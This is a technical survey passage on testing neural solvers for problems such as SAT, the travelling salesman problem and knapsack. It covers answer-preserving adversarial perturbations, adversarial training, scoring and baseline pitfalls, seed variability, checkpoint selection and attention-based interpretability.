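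- If the formula has a known solution, add or remove any literals, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. The same solution still works.
- If the formula has no solution, remove literals, leaving at least one in each clause. Each removal takes away a way to satisfy the clause and adds none.
- If the formula has no solution, add, remove or rewrite clauses, as long as some group of clauses that cannot all be true together remains.

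In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here the change is to add a city $Z$. The extra distance from visiting $Z$ between cities $A$ and $B$ is

$$\delta(A,B)=\omega(A,Z)+\omega(Z,B)-\omega(A,B)$$

where $\omega$ is the distance between two cities. If $P$ and $Q$ are neighbours on the best old route and $\delta(P,Q)$ is smaller than $\delta$ for every other pair, the best new route is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$.

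To see why, suppose the best new route visits $Z$ between $R$ and $S$ instead. Removing $Z$ leaves a route through the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old optimum, so the new route's length is at least the old optimum plus $\delta(R,S)$. Inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ in the old best route gives a length of the old optimum plus $\delta(P,Q)$, which is less, so the supposed route was not the best. For example, consider a square with sides of length 1 and a city at each corner, and add a city 0.1 above the middle of the bottom side. Visiting it between the two bottom corners adds 0.02 to the trip. Visiting it between any other two corners adds at least 0.12, so the new optimum is 4.02.

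Geisler and colleagues searched for damaging changes using the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Because a literal is either in a clause or not, they temporarily allowed fractional membership between 0 and 1. They took up to 500 gradient steps, adjusting the changes after each one to satisfy the rules and the budget. They then treated the fractions as probabilities, sampled 20 sets of all-or-nothing changes and kept the set with the highest loss. For the travelling salesman problem, they moved the coordinates of five added cities and left out any city that still broke the insertion rule.

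The attacks mainly targeted NeuroSAT, a message-passing network that reads a formula as a graph of literals and clauses and predicts whether it has a solution. On formulas that have a solution, accuracy fell below 50% with changes to 0.2% of the literals, and below 20% with changes to at most 5%. Formulas without a solution were harder to attack, and deleting literals caused wrong predictions on about 30% of them. One possible reason is that NeuroSAT predicts "no solution" unless it finds one, so an attack on a solvable formula only has to stop it from finding one.

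Half of the test formulas have a solution, so a program that always answers "no solution" scores 50% with or without an attack. Under attack, NeuroSAT scored 50.0% on formulas with 10 to 40 variables and 39.4% on those with 50 to 100. The weakness was specific to the network, since the altered formulas were not hard in general: two conventional solvers took less time on the altered unsolvable formulas than on the originals, and about the same time or slightly longer on the solvable ones.

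One network was trained to decide whether a travelling salesman problem has a route below a given length. In most cases where such a route existed, adding five cities made the network answer incorrectly. Adding five cities also lengthened the routes of a second network, ConvTSP, to more than 2% above the optimum on 20-city problems. For comparison, a simple rule that repeatedly inserts the farthest city produces routes about 2.3% above the optimum on ordinary instances.

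Geisler and colleagues then trained NeuroSAT for ten more passes through the data, with attacked formulas making up 5% of it. On the larger formulas, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 44.4% under attack and from 81.1% to 82.7% without attacks. When they instead added 10% more ordinary training data, accuracy was 37.9% under attack and 81.2% without. The gains from training on attacked formulas were small, and the network trained this way did slightly worse on SATLIB, an outside benchmark.

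### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Training image classifiers on attacked images often makes them less accurate on ordinary ones. Geisler and colleagues argue that learned solvers can avoid this trade-off. With sound perturbations, every altered instance has a correct label, so a perfect solver has zero loss on both the original and the altered instances. Therefore, any network that reaches the lowest possible loss under attack also reaches it on ordinary instances.

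The argument shows that a network that can represent the correct answers everywhere has no trade-off. Real networks have limited capacity, and Zhou and colleagues found that the trade-off did occur in practice. They attacked POMO, a network that builds a route one city at a time, by shifting the cities' coordinates along the gradient, and used the exact solver Concorde to find the new optimum for each attacked instance. The table gives the average excess length of the routes on 100-city problems.

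| Solver | Ordinary instances | Attacks found on the original POMO | Attacks found on the solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 0.144% | 35.803% | 35.803% |
| One network after adversarial training | 0.365% | 0.390% | 0.330% |
| Three such networks, best route kept | 0.255% | 0.295% | 0.243% |
| Three networks trained together | 0.118% | 0.236% | 0.217% |

Adversarial training removed almost all of the damage, but it more than doubled the excess length on ordinary instances. It also made the single network worse on cities arranged in new patterns. Zhou and colleagues' own method, in the last row, did better on both counts. It assigns training instances to whichever of three networks should benefit most and keeps the best of their three routes. Part of its advantage comes from running three networks, but the method in the third row also runs three and still did worse than the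 original POMO on ordinary instances. A single network with more than three times as many weights had an excess of 0.335% on ordinary instances, so total size doesn't fully explain the advantage either.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, later extended these tests to solvers for routing problems with several goals, such as minimizing two different travel costs at once. These solvers also take a set of preferences as input, which specifies how much each goal matters. Because a solver can be reliable for one set and poor for another, the attack builds hard instances for each set separately. Retraining on these instances, with extra weight on preferences where the solver did badly, improved results on both attacked instances and new distributions.

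*Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) shows that existing networks also fail without an attack, with consistently poor worst-case results on some realistic arrangements of cities. The study introduces a test set of realistic problems that all have 50 cities, so the effect of a new arrangement is not confused with that of a larger size. Training on more varied artificial cities helped mostly in the worst cases, which an average score can hide.

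### Sound changes for the nine tasks

Similar rules exist for the tasks that recur in this field. Each change below keeps the answer the same.

| Task | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs shortest paths | Lengthen an edge that is longer than the shortest distance between its ends | No shortest path uses it |
| 0/1 knapsack | Lower the value of an item outside the best selection | The best total stays the same and no other total rises |
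| Convex hull | Move an interior point elsewhere inside the hull | The same corners still enclose every point |
| Connectivity | Add an edge between two nodes of one component | A path already joins them |
| Quickselect | Change a number without moving it past the k-th smallest | The same numbers are still smaller |
| Subset sum or 3SUM, answer "yes" | Change a number outside a known solution | The solution still adds up to the target |
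| Subset sum, answer "no", positive numbers | Replace a number with one above the target | No solution can use the new number |
| Balanced partition with difference 0 | Move an amount from one number to another in the same group | Both sums stay the same, and 0 is the minimum |
| Coin change | Replace a coin the best answer does not use with one above the amount | The new coin cannot help make the amount |

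Some of these changes make an instance easier. On the map with roads A–B, B–C and A–C of 2, 3 and 7 km, the shortest route from A to C goes through B and is 5 km long. Lengthening A–C to 9 km makes the direct road easier to rule out, while shortening it to 5.1 km makes the two routes almost equal. Neither change alters any shortest distance. A hard test needs changes that approach the point where the answer switches. For knapsack, the tester can find that point by rerunning the exact solver with an unchosen item forced into the bag. The drop in the best total value is how much the item's value can rise before the answer changes.

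### Attacks that need no gradient or no optimum

When no simple rule gives the new answer, recomputing a small part of the problem may be enough. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested networks that count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles or rings of four nodes. Adding or removing an edge can affect only patterns that contain both of its ends. If $S$ is the set of nodes close to one end, the new count is

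$$C(\tilde G)=C(G)+C(\tilde G_S)-C(G_S)$$

where $G_S$ and $\tilde G_S$ are the parts of the old and new graphs on those nodes.

The search tries single-edge changes without using gradients, keeps the one that raises the error most and repeats until the budget runs out. An attack succeeds only if the network's output rounds to the right count before the change and to a wrong count afterwards. The error must also grow by a set proportion, so a shift from 3.49 to 3.51 does not qualify as a failure when the right answer is 3.

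One of the networks, I²-GNN, can provably count any four-node pattern if given suitable weights. The trained networks still scored 0.88 on four-node rings, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less robust across budgets. The score was 0.76 when the search could use only changes that kept the correct count the same, so most of the weakness does not depend on the count changing. On triangles, the two scores were 0.20 and 0.

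Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, introduced a method called ROCO that does not require the optimal answer at all. It allows only changes that cannot make the optimum worse, such as halving the distance between two cities or removing a rule that one job must finish before another starts. Let $c^*$ be the optimal cost and $c_f$ the solver's cost, before and after changing problem $Q$ to $\tilde Q$. Then

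$$c^*(\tilde Q)\le c^*(Q)\ \text{ and }\ c_f(\tilde Q)>c_f(Q)\ \Rightarrow\ c_f(\tilde Q)-c^*(\tilde Q)>c_f(Q)-c^*(Q)$$

If a solver's route gets longer after a road gets shorter, the solver must have moved further from the optimum. An exact algorithm that runs to completion never fails this test. But a solver can pass the test and still get worse relative to the optimum, for example if the optimal route shortens by 5% and the solver's route by only 1%.

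ROCO treats the solver as a black box, so it also works on conventional programs. On 50-city problems with different distances in each direction, random halving shortened the routes of the learned solver MatNet by 0.8% on average, while the strongest search lengthened them by 2.2%. The same kind of search lengthened routes by 10.3% for a simple rule that always goes to the nearest unvisited city, and by 0.3% for the specialized program LKH3. Under a time limit, the commercial solver Gurobi lost more than 20% of its solution quality on some attacked problems. A failure under attack therefore shows that a solver is not exact, but not that it has learned no rule, since a hand-written heuristic can fail in the same way.

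### Changes that should alter the answer

A network that ignores every change to its input will pass a test in which the correct answer always stays the same. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, showed that such tests can mislead testers in practice. Their networks mark which edges of a graph belong to its minimum spanning tree. An edge is outside the tree exactly when it is the heaviest on some cycle. Attaching a new piece of graph by a single edge creates no cycle through an old edge, so every old label stays correct.

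A graph transformer trained on 16-node graphs often failed this test at larger sizes. Dong and Qin attached 64-node pieces to 64-node graphs that the transformer had solved perfectly, and it changed at least one of its earlier labels on 53.3% to 65.9% of them, depending on the training run. Leaving out the connecting edge made little difference. Much of the failure is probably due to graph size, since the combined graph has 128 nodes. With 16-node graphs and 16-node pieces, the transformer changed a label in only 2.91% of cases.

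Dong and Qin then trained the network to keep its predictions the same after such attachments. The failure rate fell to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the method, and accuracy on unaltered graphs hardly changed. To test whether the network had merely learned to ignore attachments, they attached pieces by two edges, which can create a new cycle and remove an old edge from the tree. They kept only cases where an exact algorithm confirmed the removal. The network changed its prediction for the removed edge in 97.6% of these cases before the extra training and in 66.0% to 79.0% afterwards.

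A different control did not detect this loss. When Dong and Qin lowered the weight of an existing edge enough to bring it into the tree, the network still responded about 99.5% of the time. The control has to resemble the change that the network learned to ignore. Running the original network separately on each block of the graph (a piece that no single node's removal can disconnect) eliminated the failures without losing either response.

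For the tasks in the table above, suitable controls are easy to build. An edge between two components joins every node in one to every node in the other. Raising the value of a chosen knapsack item by $a$ raises the best total by exactly $a$, since no other selection can gain more. For shortest paths on an undirected graph, shortening the edge between $u$ and $v$ to $w$ gives the new distances

$$d'(i,j)=\min\{d(i,j),\ d(i,u)+w+d(v,j),\ d(i,v)+w+d(u,j)\}$$

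### Networks that only look robust

A weak attack can miss a network's errors. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments, one random set of allowed changes lowered NeuroSAT's accuracy on solvable formulas from 79% to 74%, while a single gradient step lowered it to 26%. Random search needed about 9,500 attempts on average to match the full attack, and the true average may be higher because they stopped at 20,000 attempts. On unsolvable formulas, the gradient attack kept improving for about 200 steps. Testers should therefore report accuracy for increasing numbers of steps until it stops falling.

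Gradient attacks can also make attention kernels hard to compare, because they work only if the gradient is informative. If a layer outputs the maximum of 3 and 7, raising the 3 slightly has no effect, so its gradient is zero. Raising it to 8 would change the output, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. A softmax layer passes some gradient to every item. Hashemi and colleagues' kernel takes several maximums, preceded by a ReLU, which has a zero gradient for negative inputs. A gradient attack may therefore find fewer errors in their network than in an equally fragile softmax network. This follows from the formulas, but the size of the effect would have to be measured. Their own perturbation test uses random changes, so it avoids this problem.

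One remedy is to attack every network with searches that don't use gradients, such as Campi and colleagues' edge-by-edge search. Another is to test each network on the attacks found for the others. In Zhou and colleagues' table, attacks found on the original POMO did slightly more damage to the retrained networks than attacks found on those networks directly. An instance should count as solved only if every attack on it fails. On short inputs, the tester can avoid the problem by trying every variant. A list of eight whole numbers from 1 to 10 has 72 variants with one number changed and 2,268 with two, so a program can find the true worst case.

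Perturbed values can also leave the training range, which turns the test into a magnitude test. Drawing replacements from the training range prevents this. Zhou et al. and Liu et al. instead rescale the coordinates of attacked cities to fit the original range, but this can move every city, so the altered instance may no longer be close to the original.

Attacks that add cities also make the input longer. Five extra cities turn a 20-city problem into a 25-city problem, and a network might do worse on any 25 cities. The tester can separate the two effects by also testing the network on the original problem with five random cities added under the same insertion rule. Any further drop under attack is then due to where the search placed its cities.

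## Scores, trivial baselines, repeated runs and signs of a wrong procedure

Even when a test's labels are correct, its scores can be misleading. The same outputs can score 98% or 27% depending on the scoring formula, and the same architecture can score 33% or 87% depending on the random seed used in training.

### Accuracy per item and per instance

Suppose a network gets each item right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It then gets a whole 64-item instance right with probability

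$$0.98^{64} \approx 0.27$$

Comparing a network's accuracy on individual nodes with the share of graphs it gets entirely right shows whether its errors cluster. When Mahdavi and colleagues doubled graph size from 16 to 32 nodes, their network for finding strongly connected components got 94.2% of nodes right. If the errors were independent, 15% of the graphs would be fully correct, but 64% were. The errors were therefore concentrated in about a third of the graphs, which averaged five wrong nodes each. A tester should look for what those graphs have in common.

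The gap can be very large when a network writes a long answer. In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) introduced AttentionSpan, a set of five tasks for language models. They fine-tuned three small models on short inputs and tested them on longer ones. The table gives percentages for one model, Llama-3.2, on four of the tasks.

| Task | Whole answers, training lengths | Whole answers, longer inputs | Single symbols, longer inputs |
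|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 95.8 | 53.8 | 96.2 |
| Addition | 96.9 | 1.6 | 64.8 |
| Multiplication | 86.0 | 0.0 | 73.9 |
| Translating symbols with a given table | 94.0 | 0.5 | 65.3 |

Spiegel and colleagues read the high symbol scores as a sign that the models partly extrapolate. This is doubtful for multiplication, because the answer includes intermediate products padded with zeros. In one of their examples, a program could get 12 of the 24 symbols right without multiplying, because they are plus signs, an equals sign or rows of zeros. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) avoids the problem by counting a binary sum as correct only if the complete output is right, including the end marker.

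### Rare answers, totals and selections

Accuracy is a poor score when one answer is rare. In Quickselect, only one number in a list of distinct numbers is the k-th smallest, so a program that always answers no gets 98.4% of items right on lists of 64. The F1 score exposes this program:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct "yes" answers, $FP$ the number of wrong "yes" answers and $FN$ the number of wrong "no" answers. A program that never answers "yes" has $TP = 0$, so its F1 on the "yes" class is zero.

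Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over several classes before applying the formula. If every item gets exactly one label and both classes are included, each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so micro-F1 equals ordinary accuracy and the always-no program again scores 98.4%. If only the rare "yes" class is included, micro-F1 is the F1 on that class. Studies that report micro-F1 therefore need to list the classes included.

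F1 is also misleading when "yes" is common. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are "yes", always answering yes gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.95 when $p$ is 0.9. A high F1 doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Mahdavi and colleagues' network had an F1 of over 98% on finding bridges but failed on nearly all of their paired graphs.

For problems that ask for the best total, the usual score is the optimality gap. If the best knapsack selection is worth $V^*$ and the network's selection is worth $V$, the gap is $(V^*-V)/V^*$. A selection worth 97 when the best is 100 has a gap of 3%. But a selection that is too heavy for the bag might be worth 110, and its gap of −10% would improve the average. The tester should therefore report the share of feasible answers (those that obey the constraints) and score an infeasible selection as an empty bag, with a gap of 100%. Averaging only over feasible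 answers would reward a network that gives infeasible answers on the hard instances. When a network outputs only the best total, as in Hashemi and colleagues' version of knapsack, there is no selection to check. Its error measures how well it estimates the total, and a network with a low error may still be unable to find the items.

### Trivial baselines and label share

A trivial baseline is a predictor that does not solve the problem. Its score shows how much of a network's score requires no solution at all. Four kinds are cheap to run:

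- Always yes or always no. The accuracy of each is the label share of that answer.
- The mean answer, for numerical tasks. Its squared error is the variance of the answers.
- A rule that reads only the target. Suppose a subset-sum generator draws eight whole numbers from 1 to 10. For solvable instances it adds up a random subset, and for unsolvable ones it draws targets from 1 to 200 until no subset matches. Most small targets have a solution, so the unsolvable instances mostly have large targets. With equal numbers of each, answering yes whenever the target is at most 80 is right about 88% of the time.
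- A rule that reads only the input size. In a test that mixes sizes, large random graphs are more often connected than small ones, so the number of nodes partly predicts the answer.

The tester has to recompute these scores for every shifted test set, because a shift can change the label share. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, set a separate baseline for each task and input size. If $a$ is the network's accuracy and $b$ is the baseline's, their normalized accuracy is

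$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

which is 0 for a network that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a network scores 85% at the training length, where always answering yes scores 50%, and 93% on longer inputs, where it scores 97%. Raw accuracy rises by eight points, but normalized accuracy falls from 0.70 to −1.33.

For numerical answers, always predicting the mean of the test answers is a fairer baseline than always predicting the training mean. Suppose the answers average 20 in training, and in the test they average 80 with a standard deviation of 10. Always answering 20 gives a mean squared error of 3,700 on the test, while always answering 80 gives 100. A network with an error of 900 easily beats the first baseline but is far worse than the second.

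Balancing the labels only stops programs that always answer "yes" or always answer "no" from scoring well. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, trained networks to decide whether a string follows a rule. They generate "yes" and "no" strings with equal probability. In about half of the attempts at a "no" string, they make a few random edits to a "yes" string and check that the result breaks the rule. These near misses were the hardest examples for the transformer in the two languages they examined.

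Two recurrent networks scored 92% on strings that state a binary sum, and the only strings they got wrong had the right format and a wrong sum. The networks may have learned to check the format without learning to add. A format checker as a baseline and a test set of only well-formed strings would both have been useful.

### How many runs a claim needs

Altabaa and colleagues trained with five seeds per setting and counted a task as solved at a given size if any one run reached 90% normalized accuracy. This suits their question of whether transformers can learn the task at all, but it is weak evidence of reliability. If each run succeeds with probability 0.2, at least one of five will succeed 67% of the time. Their length tests combined three model sizes, nine position codes and five seeds, for a total of 135 networks per task. Even if each network had only a 1% chance of success, at least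 one would succeed 74% of the time. The many attempts make their negative results stronger evidence, such as their grading of graph reachability (whether a path joins two nodes) as unsolved on longer inputs.

A run of successes also leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is $r$, all $n$ runs succeed with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate:

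$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 23 runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 12%. With three runs and no failures, the limit is 63%, and three is the number of runs used for many of Mahdavi and colleagues' averages. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

Training both versions of a network from the same seeds makes the comparison more precise. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, who saw six of 23 networks flood, repeated the training with the same seeds but stopped the training signal from passing between steps, and none of the 23 flooded. The two versions therefore differed in six pairs, and in all six only the original network flooded. If the change had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and all six would go the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 0.031$. Correcting for the study's other comparisons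 raises this to 0.16, so the evidence for this remedy is suggestive at best.

For average scores, the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus $t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across the $n$ seeds and $t$ is 2.45 for seven seeds. Adding test instances does not shrink this interval much if most of the variation is between seeds. If every network is tested on the same instances, the interval also leaves out how much the mean would change with a different draw of instances.

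### The memory-writes study

*Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) studied the variation between seeds directly. The networks had to keep a running total, modulo 5, of digits from 0 to 4. They were trained on sequences of 1 to 40 digits, with the correct total as a label at every position. The main score is accuracy at the last position, where random guessing gets 20%.

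The baseline network has three layers. Each layer stores its memory as a set of angles and adds an update to them at every step, and its attention reaches back only five positions. One alternative lets the top layer's attention reach back 40 positions when it reads the stored memory. The other keeps the short reach but adds a module that attends to the last 40 proposed updates and can correct each new update by at most 0.05 radians.

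For each seed, the baseline and the update-attention network started with identical values for all their shared weights and were trained on the same sequences in the same order. The extra module's initial weights came from a separate random stream, so adding it did not change the shared weights' starting values. Every network was trained for 40,000 updates and tested on the same 1,024 sequences at each length. The table gives the percentage correct at length 80.

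| Seed | Baseline | Attention to memory | Attention to updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 79.9 |
| 43 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| 44 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 65.7 |
| 45 | 86.3 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| 46 | 33.1 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| 47 | 86.6 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| 48 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 61.5 |
| Mean | 69.2 | 74.8 | 70.8 |
| Standard deviation | 22.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Trainable parameters | 1,182,213 | 1,182,213 | 1,247,749 |

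At length 40, all three designs averaged about 99%, so an in-distribution test would have missed these differences. The update module did 29 points better than the baseline with seed 46 and 17 points worse with seed 43, so testing only one seed could have made it look either helpful or harmful. The average paired difference is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval of about ±16, so there is no good evidence that the module changes the mean.

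The evidence for a smaller spread is better. Seven runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are close to normally distributed, its 95% intervals are 14 to 49 points for the baseline and 5 to 18 for the update module. Goo and colleagues also chose the limit of 0.05 radians partly because it gave a small spread on seeds 42 to 44, which favours the module on those seeds. But the four seeds they added later show the same pattern, with standard deviations of 25.2 points for the baseline and 9.9 for the module. Attention to memory reduced the spread slightly more than the update module did, with no extra parameters.

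Switching off the module's corrections after training left the average at 70.6% and the standard deviation at 8.6, so the module mainly changed what the rest of the network learned. Blocking the training signal that flows back through the module's inputs lowered the average to 65.3% and raised the standard deviation to 12.4.

Placement also affected the scores. In the bottom layer, with three seeds, attention to memory scored 19.4%, attention to updates 62.6% and the baseline 71.1%. Switching the corrections off there reduced the update module's score to 22.6%. The standard deviation for attention to memory was only 0.5 points because every run performed at chance level. At length 320, all the designs in the table averaged between 21% and 23%, so none had learned a rule that holds at every length.

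### Choosing which network to test

Goo and colleagues tested each network after its last training update. When they instead used the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest loss on length-40 sequences, the baseline averaged 74.9% and the update module 71.8%. This reversed the order of the two means, although neither way of choosing a checkpoint used longer sequences.

Validation data that resemble the training data can fail to show how well a network handles the shift. Mahdavi and colleagues mixed the weights of pairs of trained networks in varying proportions and found that in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on larger inputs did not rise and fall together. Over part of one path between two networks, they moved in opposite directions. Many studies still use such data to select checkpoints because this keeps test results out of the selection. *Recurrent Looped Transformer*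 (2026), for example, takes the checkpoint with the lowest in-distribution validation loss, and the earliest one in a tie. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns language models, recommends comparing any selection rule with simply keeping the final checkpoint.

Choosing the checkpoint that does best on the shifted test leaks test information into the choice. If 20 checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 81% by luck on a test of 64 instances. Real checkpoints share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, and a larger test reduces it. Even with a large test, the choice still uses answers that nobody would have when applying the network to a new kind of input. The same applies to choosing learning rates, architectures or the best of several seeds.

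A third, intermediate shift avoids both problems. Butoi and colleagues used one for validation. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, validated on strings of up to either 40 or 80, and tested on strings of up to 500. On parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s), simple recurrent networks reached 100% with the longer validation set and 71% with the shorter one. However, the 100% is the best test score from 40 runs and the 71% is a mean over ten, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the validation set.

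The same scheme extends to the other two shifts. These ranges are examples:

| Shift | Training | Selection | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 16 items | 32 items | 64 to 1,024 items |
| Magnitude | Numbers from 1 to 10 | Numbers up to 30 | Numbers up to 1,000 |
| Perturbation | Unaltered instances | Random sound changes | Sound changes found by a search |

The tester should fix the selection rule in advance, give every architecture the same number of runs and settings to choose from, and report results for the final checkpoint as well as the selected one. Results at the size used for selection no longer count as a test. An intermediate shift can also be too mild to expose a failure. Several of the networks that flooded were correct for more than ten steps, so they would have passed selection on slightly deeper graphs.

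### Whether a right answer shows a right procedure

A solver that passes length, magnitude and perturbation tests is less likely to rely on a narrow shortcut, but many procedures can give the same answers on a finite set of tests. Looking inside the network can help tell these procedures apart.

The CLRS network that Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined often had a sorted answer long before insertion sort would have finished. This may be explained by the network having largely ignored the hints, since in their training curves the loss on the final answer fell quickly while the loss on the hints hardly moved. They examined only lists of 16 numbers, so these results do not show that the early answers lead to errors on longer lists.

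They then built a network whose steps can be inspected. It arranges the list as a chain in which only neighbours can exchange numbers. Each position holds a number and a four-bit code for its role, such as "the number now being inserted". At each step the network receives the result of every comparison between neighbours, selects which numbers to swap and updates the codes. It rounds the codes to exact bits before the next step, so it cannot carry a hidden partial answer forward. An extra node collects information from the whole chain and signals when the current number has reached its place.

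After training on lists of 16 numbers, this network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, and every code matched insertion sort. The matching codes are direct evidence about the procedure, which the final answers alone could not provide. But much of the algorithm was built in, and training supervised every step. When the extra node's signal had no separate training target, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. The experiment shows that a network can execute insertion sort, but it gives little reason to expect that a network trained only on answers would learn to do so.

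AttentionSpan makes a similar check on ordinary language models. For each symbol of the answer, a program that runs the known algorithm marks the earlier symbols that the model needs. To reverse a string, for example, the model needs the matching symbol from the other end. Spiegel and colleagues then measured how much attention reached the marked symbols. They combined the layers by a method called attention rollout:

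$$R=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_{l,h}+I\Big)$$

Here $A_{l,h}$ is the matrix of attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the path that carries each symbol's own vector around the layer.

In string reversal, Llama-3.2 placed 4.6% of the combined weight on the marked symbols when it was right and 2.4% when it was wrong. The difference was sometimes tiny for the other models. On the translation task, for example, Gemma placed 5.0% on them when it was right and 4.9% when it was wrong. Input length might explain part of the pattern, because longer inputs can both spread attention and cause more errors.

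An intervention gives stronger evidence. Spiegel and colleagues picked the heads that attended most to the marked symbols on short inputs. On longer inputs, they added a constant to those heads' weights on the marked symbols, which raised accuracy by up to 90 percentage points. Misplaced attention was therefore a major cause of the errors. But in string reversal the marked symbol is the answer, so the intervention also marks which symbol to copy. The result shows that the later layers can use the right symbol once they receive it, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to find it. Spiegel and colleagues also tuned the number of heads to get the largest improvement, so 90 points is a best case.

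### What an attention heat map can show

A heat map of attention weights is a grid of colours with one row for each item that collects information and one column for each item it collects from. It can show how the weights change as inputs grow. In string reversal, Spiegel and colleagues found that the weight often stayed concentrated but moved to a distant, wrong symbol, whereas dispersion would have spread it thinly. They suspect that the position codes cause this, but did not test it. If they are right, a sharper attention kernel would not fix the error, because it would still select the wrong symbol.

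A heat map does not show how much each item contributes to the output. Suppose one item has weight 0.9 and value 0, and another has weight 0.1 and value 5. The output is 0.5, all of it from the second item, which looks unimportant on the map. An earlier layer may also have copied information between positions, so a bright cell need not refer to the original item in that column. Rollout is meant to trace such movement but, as Spiegel and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the feedforward layers, which could cancel what attention brings in. They also note that attention to irrelevant items can be harmless. How sharp or diffuse a map is therefore does not prove whether the procedure is right.

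Attention maps are more useful when the tester chooses the heads by a fixed rule on training-length inputs, measures the weight on the needed items over the whole test set, and then intervenes. The tester can change an item that the algorithm ignores and check whether the answer changes. As a control, the tester can also move attention to a wrong item. In string reversal, the model should then output that wrong symbol. Comparing maps between kernels needs care, because a kernel that takes maximums has no softmax weights that add up to one. Its map may be sharp only because of how it selects items, even if it selects the wrong ones.

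## Comparisons that change only the attention kernel

A learned solver with a new attention kernel may beat one with softmax for reasons other than the kernel. New kernels often come with extra weights or input maps, and the softmax network may have had worse inputs or an unsuitable learning rate.

### The kernels, step by step

In the softmax kernel described earlier, the score $e_{ij}$ of item $j$ for the collecting item $i$ is the dot product $q_i^{\top}k_j$, and the output is the average of the values $v_j$ with softmax weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The temperature $\theta$ is usually $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the query vector, and does not change with input length.

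Veličković and colleagues proposed an adaptive temperature, which falls when the weights are spread too thinly. The kernel first computes the weights at temperature 1 and measures their spread by the entropy $H_i=-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}$. This is 0 when one item has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ items share it equally. The kernel then computes the weights again at a new temperature:

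$$\frac{1}{\theta_i}=\max\big(1,\;-1.791+4.917H_i-2.3H_i^2+0.481H_i^3-0.037H_i^4\big)$$

To get this polynomial, they collected inputs on which a trained network had given the highest score to a wrong item, found the temperature that put the most weight on the right one, and fitted a curve. With the printed coefficients, the polynomial exceeds 1 only for entropies between about 0.85 and 5.94, so the kernel has no effect when the weights have higher entropy than an even split over about 380 items. Within that range, it multiplies the scores by at most about 2.4.

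The measured gains are small. In maximum retrieval, the network has to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Veličković and colleagues trained softmax networks on sets of at most 16 items and switched to the adaptive temperature only for testing. Average accuracy over ten seeds rose from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% with 4,096. The weights were identical, so the kernel must account for the difference. Switching only for testing did not work for Gemma 2B on a text version of CLRS-30, where one number often spans several tokens and attention should not concentrate on just one. Training Gemma with the adaptive temperature helped on nearly all of the thirty algorithms.

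Another kernel multiplies every score by $\ln n$ and a constant $s$. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax (2025) is a recent example. The weights become

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{n^{s e_{ij}}}{\sum_l n^{s e_{il}}}$$

If the right item's score exceeds those of $n-1$ equal rivals by $\Delta$, its attention weight is $n^{s\Delta}/(n^{s\Delta}+n-1)$. As $n$ grows, this weight approaches 1 if $s\Delta$ is above 1 and 0 if it is below, so the kernel prevents dispersion as long as the lead does not shrink. In maximum retrieval the lead shrinks, because the top two of $n$ random priorities between 0 and 1 differ by $1/(n+1)$ on average, which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00024 for 4,096. Between those sizes, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 240, while $\ln n$ only triples.

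The tropical attention of Hashemi and colleagues replaces both the dot product and the average. Their pseudocode has five steps:

1. Ordinary linear maps turn each item's features into three vectors. The layer applies $\log(\mathrm{ReLU}(\cdot))$ to every entry and subtracts a learned offset $\lambda_i$, one number for each input position $i$. Call the results $q'_i$, $k'_i$ and $v'_i$.
2. Three further matrices act on these vectors by "max-plus" multiplication, which replaces products with sums and sums with maximums. For the queries, $q_{id}=\max_t\,(q'_{it}+W^{Q}_{dt})$, and likewise for keys and values.
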